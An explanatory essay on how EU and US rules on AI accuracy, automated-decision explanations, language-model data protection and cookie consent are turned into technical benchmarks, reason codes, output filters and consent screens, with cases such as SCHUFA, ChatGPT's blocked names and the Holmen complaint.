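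Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, proposes the average accuracy of people who do the same task as a general minimum. If a conventional technical system in common use is more accurate than people, its accuracy becomes the minimum instead. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and companies, published the paper. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that supported the project.

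If other AI systems already do the task, the comparison should include the state-of-the-art ones. To keep one exceptional product from setting the standard for everyone, Schnurr would count a level of accuracy as state of the art only after it had been established for a reasonable time. A provider that met the benchmark could gain a presumption of conformity. A system below the minimum could still go on sale if it had important benefits to society and the provider proved that they outweighed the risks. For tasks without an accepted metric, someone would have to judge case by case whether the system is accurate enough to avoid causing risks to its users or a subgroup of them.

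This would give many providers a figure they could look up or measure before building anything. The minimum would also rise as the technology improved, largely in line with the aim of Recital 74. But the earlier choices would remain. Suppose that, among the same 10,000 people, an average dermatologist would find 17 of the 20 melanomas and raise 499 false alarms. The dermatologist would have higher accuracy than the detector (95% against 90%) but lower recall (85% against 95%). If the errors are weighted by harm, the detector is better only if a miss is more than about 250 times as bad as a false alarm.

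Schnurr recognises this difficulty and recommends guidelines or technical standards for each area of risk, which could specify the metrics, test procedures and test sets. For a melanoma detector, such a document would settle most of the choices the general benchmark leaves open. But someone would have to write one for every area, from exam scoring to border control, and as of December 2026 even the general technical standard on accuracy is unfinished.

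### The missing technical standard on accuracy

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues refer to the planned technical standard as prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a European draft), but that number is now out of date. In February 2026, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce, still described prEN 18229-2 as a joint draft on accuracy and robustness. The draft's working group was about to send it to the Commission, the last step before a public enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed prEN 18229-2 as a draft on transparency.

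Accuracy now has its own draft standard number, prEN 18229-4. The project entry from DIN, the German standards body, is titled *AI trustworthiness framework*. It gives a start date of 4 August 2026 and lists a planned number but no draft text. DIN lists robustness separately as Part 5, with the same start date.

Other parts of the series are further along. The draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for enquiry in May. DIN published the draft on human oversight in August, with comments due by 7 October.

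The only harmonised standard so far, on quality management, gives some idea of how long the others might take. In late October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that the enquiry on its draft would open within weeks. According to ETUC, the draft failed to win enough votes and drew 1,288 comments. The Commission cited the finished standard in October 2026, about a year after the enquiry began. At that pace, the accuracy draft would have to enter its enquiry around the end of 2026 to be ready before the duties for Annex III systems begin in December 2027. It might move faster, because CEN-CENELEC has exceptionally allowed AI Act drafts to skip the final formal vote after a successful enquiry.

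The published scope of the new draft is brief. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the document will contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected the earlier joint draft to cover how providers should select, measure and validate metrics and what they should document. They did not expect it to specify which errors are acceptable or what score is high enough. Standards bodies usually avoid questions of value, and this text has to cover AI systems used for exam scoring as well as for skin cancer.

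More specialised documents may help with the measurements. Portail Qualité lists a European draft on evaluating computer vision systems, such as a melanoma detector, and international work on evaluating language systems. According to ETUC, the language document explains how to select, carry out and interpret evaluation methods. This should make it harder to run a test badly, but somebody still has to decide whether the resulting score is acceptable.

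### Whether a procedural technical standard is enough

The case for a procedural technical standard is that AI systems have such varied uses. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues worry about how providers will use their freedom, but still conclude that neither prescribed metrics nor uniform thresholds can work across the whole Act. A common procedure would at least require each provider to write down its reasons, which an auditor could challenge. Schnurr adds that shared practices lower the cost of compliance and make it easier for deployers to compare products.

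The objection is that a provider can follow every step of a procedure and still pick a convenient metric. The maker of the cautious melanoma detector could report its F-score with β = 2 and truthfully explain that this version favours recall. A reader would have to redo the calculation to discover that the product misses eight cancers in twenty. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues fear that providers may comply by doing what machine-learning researchers usually do, comparing models on a common score rather than studying the harm their errors do in use. They also note that outside auditors and authorities may lack the access and resources to examine such choices properly.

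This worry is more serious for products such as CV-sorting programs, whose providers assess themselves. A melanoma detector would probably count as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, so an independent assessor would at least read the provider's justification before the detector went on sale.

A more prescriptive technical standard would shift the choice of metrics and thresholds from companies to a committee, but critics distrust the committee too. The European Ombudsman's inquiry into the drafting process followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, about the process's transparency and the range of experts involved. ETUC notes that all the unfinished projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. Even a draft open for public comment may cost money to read. DIN charges from €105.20 for the draft on human oversight. Still,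 outsiders can usually learn more about a published technical standard than about a company's internal decision to set a threshold at 90%.

A procedural technical standard could also make it harder for providers to make convenient choices, without setting any numbers. It could require them to record their metrics, the groups they will examine, how serious each type of error is relative to the others, and the acceptance threshold before they see the test results. The maker of the cautious detector could then no longer try several scores and report the most flattering one. It could still choose a weak threshold in advance, but it would have to defend that threshold without knowing whether its product would pass.

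## Transparency duties as explanations and reason codes

A provider defends its accuracy threshold to auditors and authorities, but the people its system decides against may also have a right to an explanation. That explanation has to be short enough for a refused applicant to read, even though the model may weigh hundreds of inputs.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone if the effects are legal or similarly significant. The right does not apply when a contract makes the decision necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide "meaningful information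 about the logic involved" in such decisions when they obtain someone's data, and Article 15 lets people request it later.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. The duty is the same whether a person or a program made the decision.

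The AI Act requires the provider to explain the system to the deployer (Article 13) and the deployer to explain a decision to the person it affects (Article 86).

| Duty | Who explains to whom | Which decisions | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | The company responsible for the data, to the person | Solely automated ones with significant effects | The "logic involved" |
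| ECOA and Regulation B | The lender, to the applicant | Refusals of credit and other adverse actions | The specific principal reasons |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider, to the deployer | None in particular: the duty covers every high-risk system | How to interpret and use the output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer, to the affected person | Significant ones based on the output of most Annex III systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

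Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It therefore matters most when an employee makes the decision with a system's help, because the GDPR right may not cover that case. A bank that buys its scoring software will also depend on the provider's Article 13 instructions to understand the outputs it has to explain.

### SCHUFA and the question of who decides

Banks often buy credit scores from agencies, so it may be unclear who owes a refused applicant an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. The applicant asked the agency to provide information about the data it held and to delete allegedly wrong entries.

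SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. That argument had some basis, because a bank employee had made the final refusal, according to the commentary *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*. But accepting it would have left a gap in the law. SCHUFA would have owed no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

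The Court closed the gap by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the Court left the German court to decide whether the score had played a determining role, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA had met the GDPR's conditions. An agency in SCHUFA's position could therefore owe "meaningful information". But as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out, the judgment did not settle what that information had to include.

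### Dun & Bradstreet and the content of an explanation

The Court addressed the content just over a year later, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

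An Austrian court ruled that this information was insufficient, but the company provided nothing more and the enforcement authority did not enforce the ruling. The customer then asked a court to enforce it. An expert appointed by that court thought she should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after her own.

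The CJEU began with the word "meaningful", which suggests that the information must be useful in some language versions of the GDPR and relevant or important in others. The Court treated these meanings as complementary and concluded that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the customer could understand which of her data it used. If the real assessment differed from the one she had seen, the company had to explain how it reached the real one.

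A complex formula or a description of every step would not satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not reduce what the company has to explain. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result.

Trade secrets do not give companies a blanket exemption either. A company that wants to withhold information must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. Austria therefore could not keep a law that generally denied people access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

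The ruling makes "meaningful" more precise mainly by excluding the extremes. "Equal weighting" is too little information, and a bare formula is no use to most people. A compliance team still has to choose which data to vary. If an applicant would have passed with either €200 more income a month or two more years at the same address, an explanation that mentioned only one of these would be true whichever the team chose.

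### How a lender turns a score into reasons

American lenders make a similar choice when they identify the "principal reason(s)" for a refusal. Under Regulation B, they cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary requires reasons that accurately describe the factors actually scored, but lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender usually produces its list of reasons in four steps.

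First, the lender attributes the score to the inputs. It picks a baseline, such as the values of a typical approved applicant, and divides the gap between the baseline's score and the applicant's among the inputs. Many lenders do this with Shapley values, a method from game theory. The lender starts with the baseline's values and replaces them one at a time with the applicant's, recording how the score changes at each step. Because the order can matter, it repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes for each input. The averages always add up to the full gap.

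Suppose a model deducts 40 points only if an applicant has both a short credit history and a high card balance. The lender starts with the inputs of an applicant who has neither and changes them one at a time. If it changes the history first, the score stays the same until it changes the balance, so the balance accounts for all 40 points. In the opposite order, the history accounts for all 40. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which gives 20 points for each input.

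The calculation needs a score for every combination of baseline and applicant values. Six inputs require 64 scores, but 20 require more than a million, so lenders often group related inputs or estimate the averages from a sample.

Second, the lender ranks the inputs by how much they lowered the score and keeps the top few. Third, it maps them to reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "length of credit history" or "too many recent inquiries". Choosing a code can require another judgement. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, treat a card's limit, balance and utilisation (the balance as a share of the limit) as one group, because any two of them determine the third. They point out that the lender cannot tell from a large group contribution whether to name a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation. Finally, the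 lender sends the applicant a notice containing the phrases.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair and colleagues, 2022) works through a case in which the lender declines anyone whose predicted probability of default exceeds 25%. For one declined applicant, the age of the credit history accounted for about 60% of the gap and the number of recent inquiries for about 31%. The adverse action notice would name those two factors, in that order.

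### How the baseline changes the top reason

These percentages depend on the baseline. Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 700 points and approves those who finish with at least 600. It deducts 1 point for each percentage point of card utilisation, 20 for each late payment, and 5 for each recent inquiry. An applicant with 70% utilisation, three late payments and four inquiries scores 550. The lender could compare this applicant with the average of those it narrowly approved, or with the average of all applicants.

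| Input | Applicant | Just approved | All applicants | Points lost against just approved | Points lost against all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 70% | 60% | 20% | 10 | **50** |
| Late payments | 3 | 1 | 1 | **40** | 40 |
| Recent inquiries | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Total score | 550 | 605 | 650 | 55 | 100 |

The inputs do not interact in this model, so each Shapley value is the difference in points between the applicant and the comparison group. The top reason is late payments when the comparison is with the just-approved group, but card utilisation when it is with all applicants, even though the applicant and the model are the same. The applicant could reach 600 and pass by paying the card down to 20%, but can only wait for the effect of genuine late payments to fade.

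Sudjianto and Burakov found the same effect in a simulation with a more realistic model. One declined applicant had a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue debt) and 53% utilisation. The delinquency was the main reason for the decline when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. The main reason changed to revolving credit, the category that includes utilisation, when the comparison was with passing applicants whose payment histories were more similar.

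Regulation B's commentary does not settle which baseline to use, because the methods it describes include comparisons with people at or slightly above the passing score and with all applicants. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) favours a baseline just above the passing score, since the notice should explain why the lender refused someone rather than approving them. Nair and colleagues allow such a baseline, but their example uses a more favourable profile, taken from the 75th percentile of each input.

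The argument for a close baseline is sensible, but a close baseline does not guarantee useful advice. In the invented example, it puts late payments first, and the applicant can do little about them.

### The US regulator's position on checklists

Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, said in two circulars that lenders using complex models may not simply tick whichever reason comes closest.

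*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. It also notes that explanation methods applied after the fact only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate. This may not be possible for the most opaque models.

*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) allows a lender to use the checklist's sample reasons only if they describe the real ones specifically and accurately. If a model marks down an applicant for their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where someone shops, "purchasing history" would probably not be enough either, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods.

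The lawyers Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) objected in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the CFPB's 2023 circular conflicted with existing law and created uncertainty.

Neither circular is still in force as guidance, because the CFPB withdrew both from 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (Federal Register, 2025). It said that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" and that it would issue guidance only where necessary and where this reduced compliance burdens. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both as withdrawn in April 2026. Liput's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026), a trade column, refers to a "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026, but this may be a mistake for Circular 2022-03, which has much the same content.

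The legal duty has survived. The circulars were policy statements that imposed no requirements of their own, and the passages they quoted from ECOA and Regulation B do not depend on them. The CFPB did not list refusal notices among the subjects of its April 2026 amendment to Regulation B. NCLC (2025), the consumer law centre, has explained how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

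However, lenders face less pressure from the regulator, which announced in the same notice that it was reducing enforcement. This matters because some lenders had skipped basic checks. JD Supra's *CFS Bites of the Month* reports that CFPB examiners found car lenders that had never validated whether their method of selecting reasons gave accurate results.

### Why explanation methods disagree

A lender that wants to validate its reasons needs to test whether they are faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect how the model behaved in the applicant's case. One established test, sufficiency, keeps only the inputs that the explanation names and checks whether the model still gives the same result. Another, comprehensiveness, removes those inputs and checks whether the result changes. Shanklin and colleagues show that established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

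Suppose a model deducts 40 points if an applicant has either a recent default or an unpaid tax bill, and this applicant has both. The notice names only the default. If the lender keeps the default and resets the tax bill, the deduction remains, so the explanation does well on sufficiency. If the lender resets the default instead, the tax bill still triggers the deduction, so the explanation does badly on comprehensiveness. The results differ because the tests measure different things, and Regulation B does not specify which test an "accurate" reason must pass.

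Shanklin and colleagues also identify a conflict between Shapley values and the purpose of the notice. In their example, a short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 units to an applicant's predicted risk (measured in log-odds), but neither adds anything without the other. Delinquency adds 3 units and inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values divide the joint effect equally, giving history and utilisation 2 units each, so a notice limited to two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Correcting either the history or the utilisation would remove all 4 units, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the utilisation figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

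Ranking inputs by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in others. If an applicant has both a default and a tax bill, and either is enough to trigger the deduction, correcting only one changes nothing, so the ranking would give both a value of zero. Shanklin and colleagues therefore propose no replacement, but ask lenders to justify splitting joint effects in light of the notice's purpose.

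### Whether people can use the reasons

Critics can argue that such explanations satisfy the wording of the law but miss its purpose. The CFPB said the US notice is meant to discourage discrimination, teach people how to improve their credit, and let them correct mistakes. The CJEU put most weight on enabling people to contest a decision. An accurate list of four phrases could still do little to achieve any of these aims.

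Research on whether explanations are useful gives this criticism some support. One alternative to a list of factors is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different result, much as the CJEU suggested. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), the loan study, found that these explanations generally lowered participants' understanding of the information on screen. Only six participants described them as helpful and easy to read. Twelve participants found rule-based explanations useful and easy to understand, but twelve complained that they were hard to understand and lacked reasoning. However, the participants were making loan decisions with an AI system's help, and a refused applicant might study an explanation more carefully.

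*The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts to assess explanations against the GDPR. The experts thought counterfactuals helped people understand a decision, but disagreed about whether people could act on them. One participant valued the chance to check that the data were correct. Another objected to explanations that described changes a customer could not make.

Naming too few reasons can also mislead people. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which examines language models' explanations of refused requests, warns that someone with three disqualifying problems who hears about only one may fix it, reapply and be refused again. It recommends naming every reason, or at least saying that there are others. The readers in its experiments were also language models, so it cannot show how often people would make this mistake. Following real applicants after a refusal would provide the strongest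 evidence, but none of these studies did so.

Even coarse reasons can expose errors, and this is the best reply to the critics. Suppose all three late payments in the example belonged to someone else with the applicant's name. An applicant who reads "late payments" can check the file, spot the error and have it removed, which would raise the score to 610 and reverse the decision. The applicant doesn't need to know about Shapley values or how many points each late payment took off the score.

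But the reply works only if the notice names the factor that contains the error. A lender that compared the applicant with everyone who applied, and gave a single reason, would have named card utilisation. The applicant might then have spent months paying down a card without learning that their file contained someone else's late payments. Listing several reasons makes this less likely, which is an argument for giving all four even when the first accounts for most of the gap.

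In the EU, applicants can also find such errors by using their separate right under Article 15 of the GDPR to see their data, including entries that the explanation leaves out. For them, the explanation matters most when the data are correct but the model has used them unreasonably, which a reason like "late payments" alone would not reveal.

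## Data-protection duties as filters, deletion and consent screens

An applicant who finds somebody else's late payments in their credit file can ask the agency to delete them, and the agency can find the entries. A company whose language model makes false statements about someone has similar duties, but the model contains no file on that person for the company to correct.

The GDPR states these duties in general terms. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate, and companies must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased on certain grounds, such as when a company no longer needs the data or has used them unlawfully, but there are exceptions, including for freedom of expression. When a company relies on consent, that consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous".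 No article specifies which steps are reasonable or which button layouts leave people free to refuse.

### Why companies cannot simply edit out a fact

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how probable each possible next token is from the text so far and from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the token that really came next and changes each weight slightly:

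new weight = old weight − η × g

Here g is the rate at which the model's error rises as that weight increases, and η is a small step size. One passage changes many weights, and millions of other passages change the same ones, so no single weight holds a person's date of birth. To undo the effect of one passage exactly, engineers would need to know how every later training step would have gone without it.

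An invented statement is even harder to remove, because it may not come from any document that the company could delete. If a model was trained on thousands of crime reports but little text about a particular man, it can follow his name with a crime story that is false even though each word is a probable continuation.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) showed in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that researchers can replace individual facts in a model by changing the weights in one part of it. But Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that such edits often failed to carry over to related facts. For example, a model edited to give a person's correct date of birth might still give the wrong age.

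Data protection authorities have also disagreed about whether the weights contain personal data. Hamburg's authority argued in a discussion paper of July 2024 that a language model does not store any. But in *Opinion 28/2024*, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, considers a model anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data from it, including through ordinary questions, is insignificant. The disagreement matters most for erasure. It matters less for accuracy, because a false answer about a named person is a problem under that duty wherever the model got it from.

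### What companies do instead

| Measure | What the company does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Removes documents and trains a new model | The new model can still invent statements |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the existing model further on corrected answers | Differently worded questions may bring back the old answer |
| Output filter | Runs a separate program that stops text containing a name or pattern | The weights stay the same, and true statements disappear too |
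| Retrieval | Has the system search for documents and answer from them, with links | The source may be wrong, or the model may misread it |
| Disclaimer | Warns users that answers may be wrong | The false statement stays on the screen |

Retraining a model without a document is the surest way to remove that document's influence, but it is far too expensive to repeat for every deletion request. A company could save up the requests until it trains its next model, although it would then have to argue that a wait of several months was not an undue delay.

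A name filter takes minutes to add, but it is crude. If 40 people share a name and one of them complains, the filter protects that person but makes the chatbot useless for questions about the other 39. It also blocks correct answers along with false ones, rather than fixing the false ones. That may suit a private person who doesn't want to appear in a chatbot's answers, but a politician or an author would probably prefer a correction.

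OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has taken the position that it can block inaccurate information but not correct it. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, allowed ChatGPT back into the country in April 2023 after a temporary ban. The Garante announced that OpenAI would let people have inaccurate information erased. OpenAI had told the regulator that correcting it was technically impossible for the time being.

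In April 2024, noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations*, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. The company offered only to block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

### The blocked names of 2024

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users encountered what may have been such a block. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, when people asked "Who is David Mayer?", the chatbot stopped partway through its answer and an error message replaced the text already on the screen. A handful of other names had the same effect.

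OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people "to protect their privacy". It later said, "One of our tools mistakenly flagged this name", and then fixed the fault for David Mayer. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several other names still triggered the error, including Brian Hood, David Faber and the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, and that OpenAI would not explain why.

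These reports show that a tool blocked certain names and that OpenAI considered one of the blocks a mistake, but not why anyone listed the names. The best evidence for a legal motive concerns Hood, an Australian mayor who was taking legal action in 2023 over ChatGPT's claim that he was among those found guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers said he had reported the bribes and was never charged (Fortune, 2023). Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* infers that OpenAI hard-coded such names to avoid legal threats.

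That inference is plausible, but it doesn't fit every case. Another report in the AI Incident Database describes a test in which ChatGPT answered normally when given the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023. The explanations for "David Mayer" are weaker. Techdirt suggested a theatre historian who had been confused on terrorist watch lists with a militant using the same name. Reddit users proposed a member of the Rothschild family, without evidence. OpenAI's first statement would be consistent with a GDPR request, but the company never said it had received one.

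### A false murder story

noyb's next complaint concerned a far more harmful error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. As noyb (2025) set out in its complaint to the Norwegian authority, all of this was false, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. A reader who knew him could therefore have recognised him and believed the rest.

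noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and "fine-tune" the model so that it produced accurate results about him. It also suggested a fine. By then OpenAI had released a model that could search the web, and noyb accepted that this might make the story less likely to reappear. Heise online reported that ChatGPT no longer produced it. Retrieval had apparently helped without anyone correcting the underlying model. It may help less when the web contains little about a person, because the search then gives the model little to use in place of its own guesses.

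OpenAI warns users that its output "may not always be accurate". noyb treats this as an admission that the company cannot comply with the accuracy principle. In a report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces, noyb's lawyer argued that a small disclaimer does not make up for spreading false information. The lawyer is right that a general warning corrects nothing, since Holmen's neighbours would still not know which parts of the story to disbelieve. But OpenAI's warning is an admission only that errors happen, and Article 5(1)(d) requires reasonable steps rather than perfect accuracy.

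The dispute is therefore about whether a company may take its technology as given when it judges which steps are reasonable. If it may, a filter, a web search and a prompt reply to complaints might be all that anyone can reasonably ask. But if the decision to release the product is also open to question, the company can't excuse itself by saying that it chose a technology it can't correct. The text of the article does not settle this.

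### The Italian fine and its annulment

The Italian case did not settle the question of accuracy, because accuracy was not among the charges. The Garante (2024) opened its investigation after a fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023 showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. In its decision of 2 November 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described as the first GDPR fine for generative AI. The Garante found that OpenAI had not reported the breach, had begun training without first identifying a legal basis, had informed people poorly, had no age checks, and had not run an information campaign that the authority had ordered.

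On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled the decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop system, the authority of the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment takes the lead in cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such establishment when ChatGPT launched, so each national authority could act. That changed on 15 February 2024, when the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before then. The court disagreed. Relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion, it held that a pending case must move to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been made.

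As PPC Land (2026) points out, the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, and that question now falls to Ireland, at least in principle. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the enforcement record in its title as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". The court's reasoning could also affect complaints about accuracy. noyb complained to the Norwegian authority, arguing that OpenAI's Irish office did not control the model. But the Rome court treated that office as OpenAI's only establishment in the area, and if other authorities agree, cases like Holmen's will go to Dublin too.

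Compliance teams thus have no ruling on which of the measures in the table is enough. EU governments have proposed an answer for sensitive data, such as health information. On 21 October 2026 the Council of member states agreed its position on the part of the Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that, under this position, training data could contain sensitive data only incidentally, and a company that found such data would have to delete them. If that was technically impossible, it would have to keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties. The law would then accept an output filter as a substitute for deletion, which is close to what companies already do.

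### Consent screens

Consent poses a different problem, because offering a fair choice is not technically difficult. Most people encounter the duty through cookie banners. The ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law, requires consent before a website stores or reads non-essential information on someone's device, and the GDPR defines valid consent. Companies turn the GDPR's requirement that consent be "freely given" into a screen by deciding how many buttons to show, where to put them, and what happens if a visitor ignores them.

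Many sites buy the consent screen from a consent management platform, a company that supplies banners and records visitors' answers. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) searched the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK and collected the banner designs from the 680 that used one of the five most common platforms. They derived three minimum requirements from EU law: visitors had to consent by an explicit act, refusing everything had to be as easy as accepting everything, and no box could be ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three, and half had no button for refusing everything.

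Nouwens and colleagues measured the effect of design by giving 40 people a browser extension that showed them different consent screens as they browsed. Removing the refusal button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Showing more detailed choices on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. It made no difference whether the notice was a banner or blocked the whole page. The sample was small, but in more than one case in five the recorded answer depended on whether the refusal button was on the first page, which is hard to reconcile with a free choice.

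In *Circumvention by design*, Soe, Nordberg and colleagues (2020) inspected the consent notices of 300 news outlets by hand. According to the review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), 297 of them used dark patterns, which are designs that steer or trick people into a choice. That category is wider than a breach of the three minimum requirements, so this result doesn't conflict with the earlier one. The review also describes experiments with more than 80,000 users in which the position of the notice, highlighted buttons and preselected options strongly affected what people chose.

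Regulators have penalised some of these designs. *Cookiescanner* (2023), which presents a tool for checking banners automatically, mentions a €150 million fine for Google over a refusal option that appeared only after an extra click. Such a fine works much like a rule, because designers who read about it know where to put the button.

A correct consent screen doesn't guarantee that the site respects the user's choice. *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024) examined 97,000 websites popular in the EU, using a program that answered the cookie notices and compared its answers with the cookies the sites then set. Among sites that offered a way to refuse, 65.4% probably still collected data after a refusal. This figure is an estimate because the program had to infer each cookie's purpose. It also can't be compared with the 2020 study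 by Nouwens and colleagues to show a trend, because that study examined screens on fewer sites and didn't test what happened after a refusal. Still, an auditor who checked only for a refusal button would have passed most of these sites.

### Proposed changes to the consent rules

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making many consent screens unnecessary. People would set their preference once, for example in the browser, and websites would have to respect it. Site designers would then have little influence over the answer. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the Council's position of October 2026 removes both articles that contained this plan.

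Instead, the Council would keep the ePrivacy rules and list six purposes that need no consent. By Cornelißen's account, they are:

- transmitting a message
- providing a service the user has asked for
- a site's own anonymous audience statistics
- audience measurement for media services
- technical security
- measuring advertisements that depend only on the page being viewed

For everything else, sites would have to let visitors refuse with one click and could not ask again for the same purpose for at least four months; the Commission had proposed six. Both requirements are easy to check, but checking them would not show whether tracking stops after a visitor refuses.

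*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany and France opposed the browser signal because they feared it would harm the European economy. noyb blamed lobbying by Google and the tracking industry. None of this is law yet. Rudl expects the European Parliament to agree on its position in February 2027. Parliament must then negotiate with the Council, and member states would have two years after that to put the cookie rules into national law.

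### What privacy staff do with open duties

These outcomes depend partly on who interprets the law inside a company. Two bodies of interview research describe that work very differently.

In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan studied chief privacy officers in the United States whom their peers considered leaders in the field. They reported that these officers had moved beyond notices and consent forms and asked whether a product would violate customers' expectations. The officers credited this partly to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, whose open-ended power to act against unfair and deceptive practices made it hard to predict what would be safe. Companies therefore needed someone to anticipate the regulator, which gave privacy officers a voice in design.

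For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Bamberger and Mulligan extended the interviews to Germany, France, Spain and the UK. They found the strongest privacy management in Germany and the United States, where companies had more room to interpret their duties. In France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, privacy staff focused more on completing the required procedures.

For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Ari Waldman interviewed engineers and other technologists further down the organisation, and lawyers at private firms who wrote privacy notices for clients. Privacy played little part in the technologists' work, and they tended to understand it narrowly, for example as giving notice or keeping data secure. *Industry Unbound* (2021) added interviews with scores of technology workers and evidence from internal documents. Waldman found that duties such as assessing a product's effect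 on privacy often became forms that staff completed so that the company had a record, while the design went ahead much as before.

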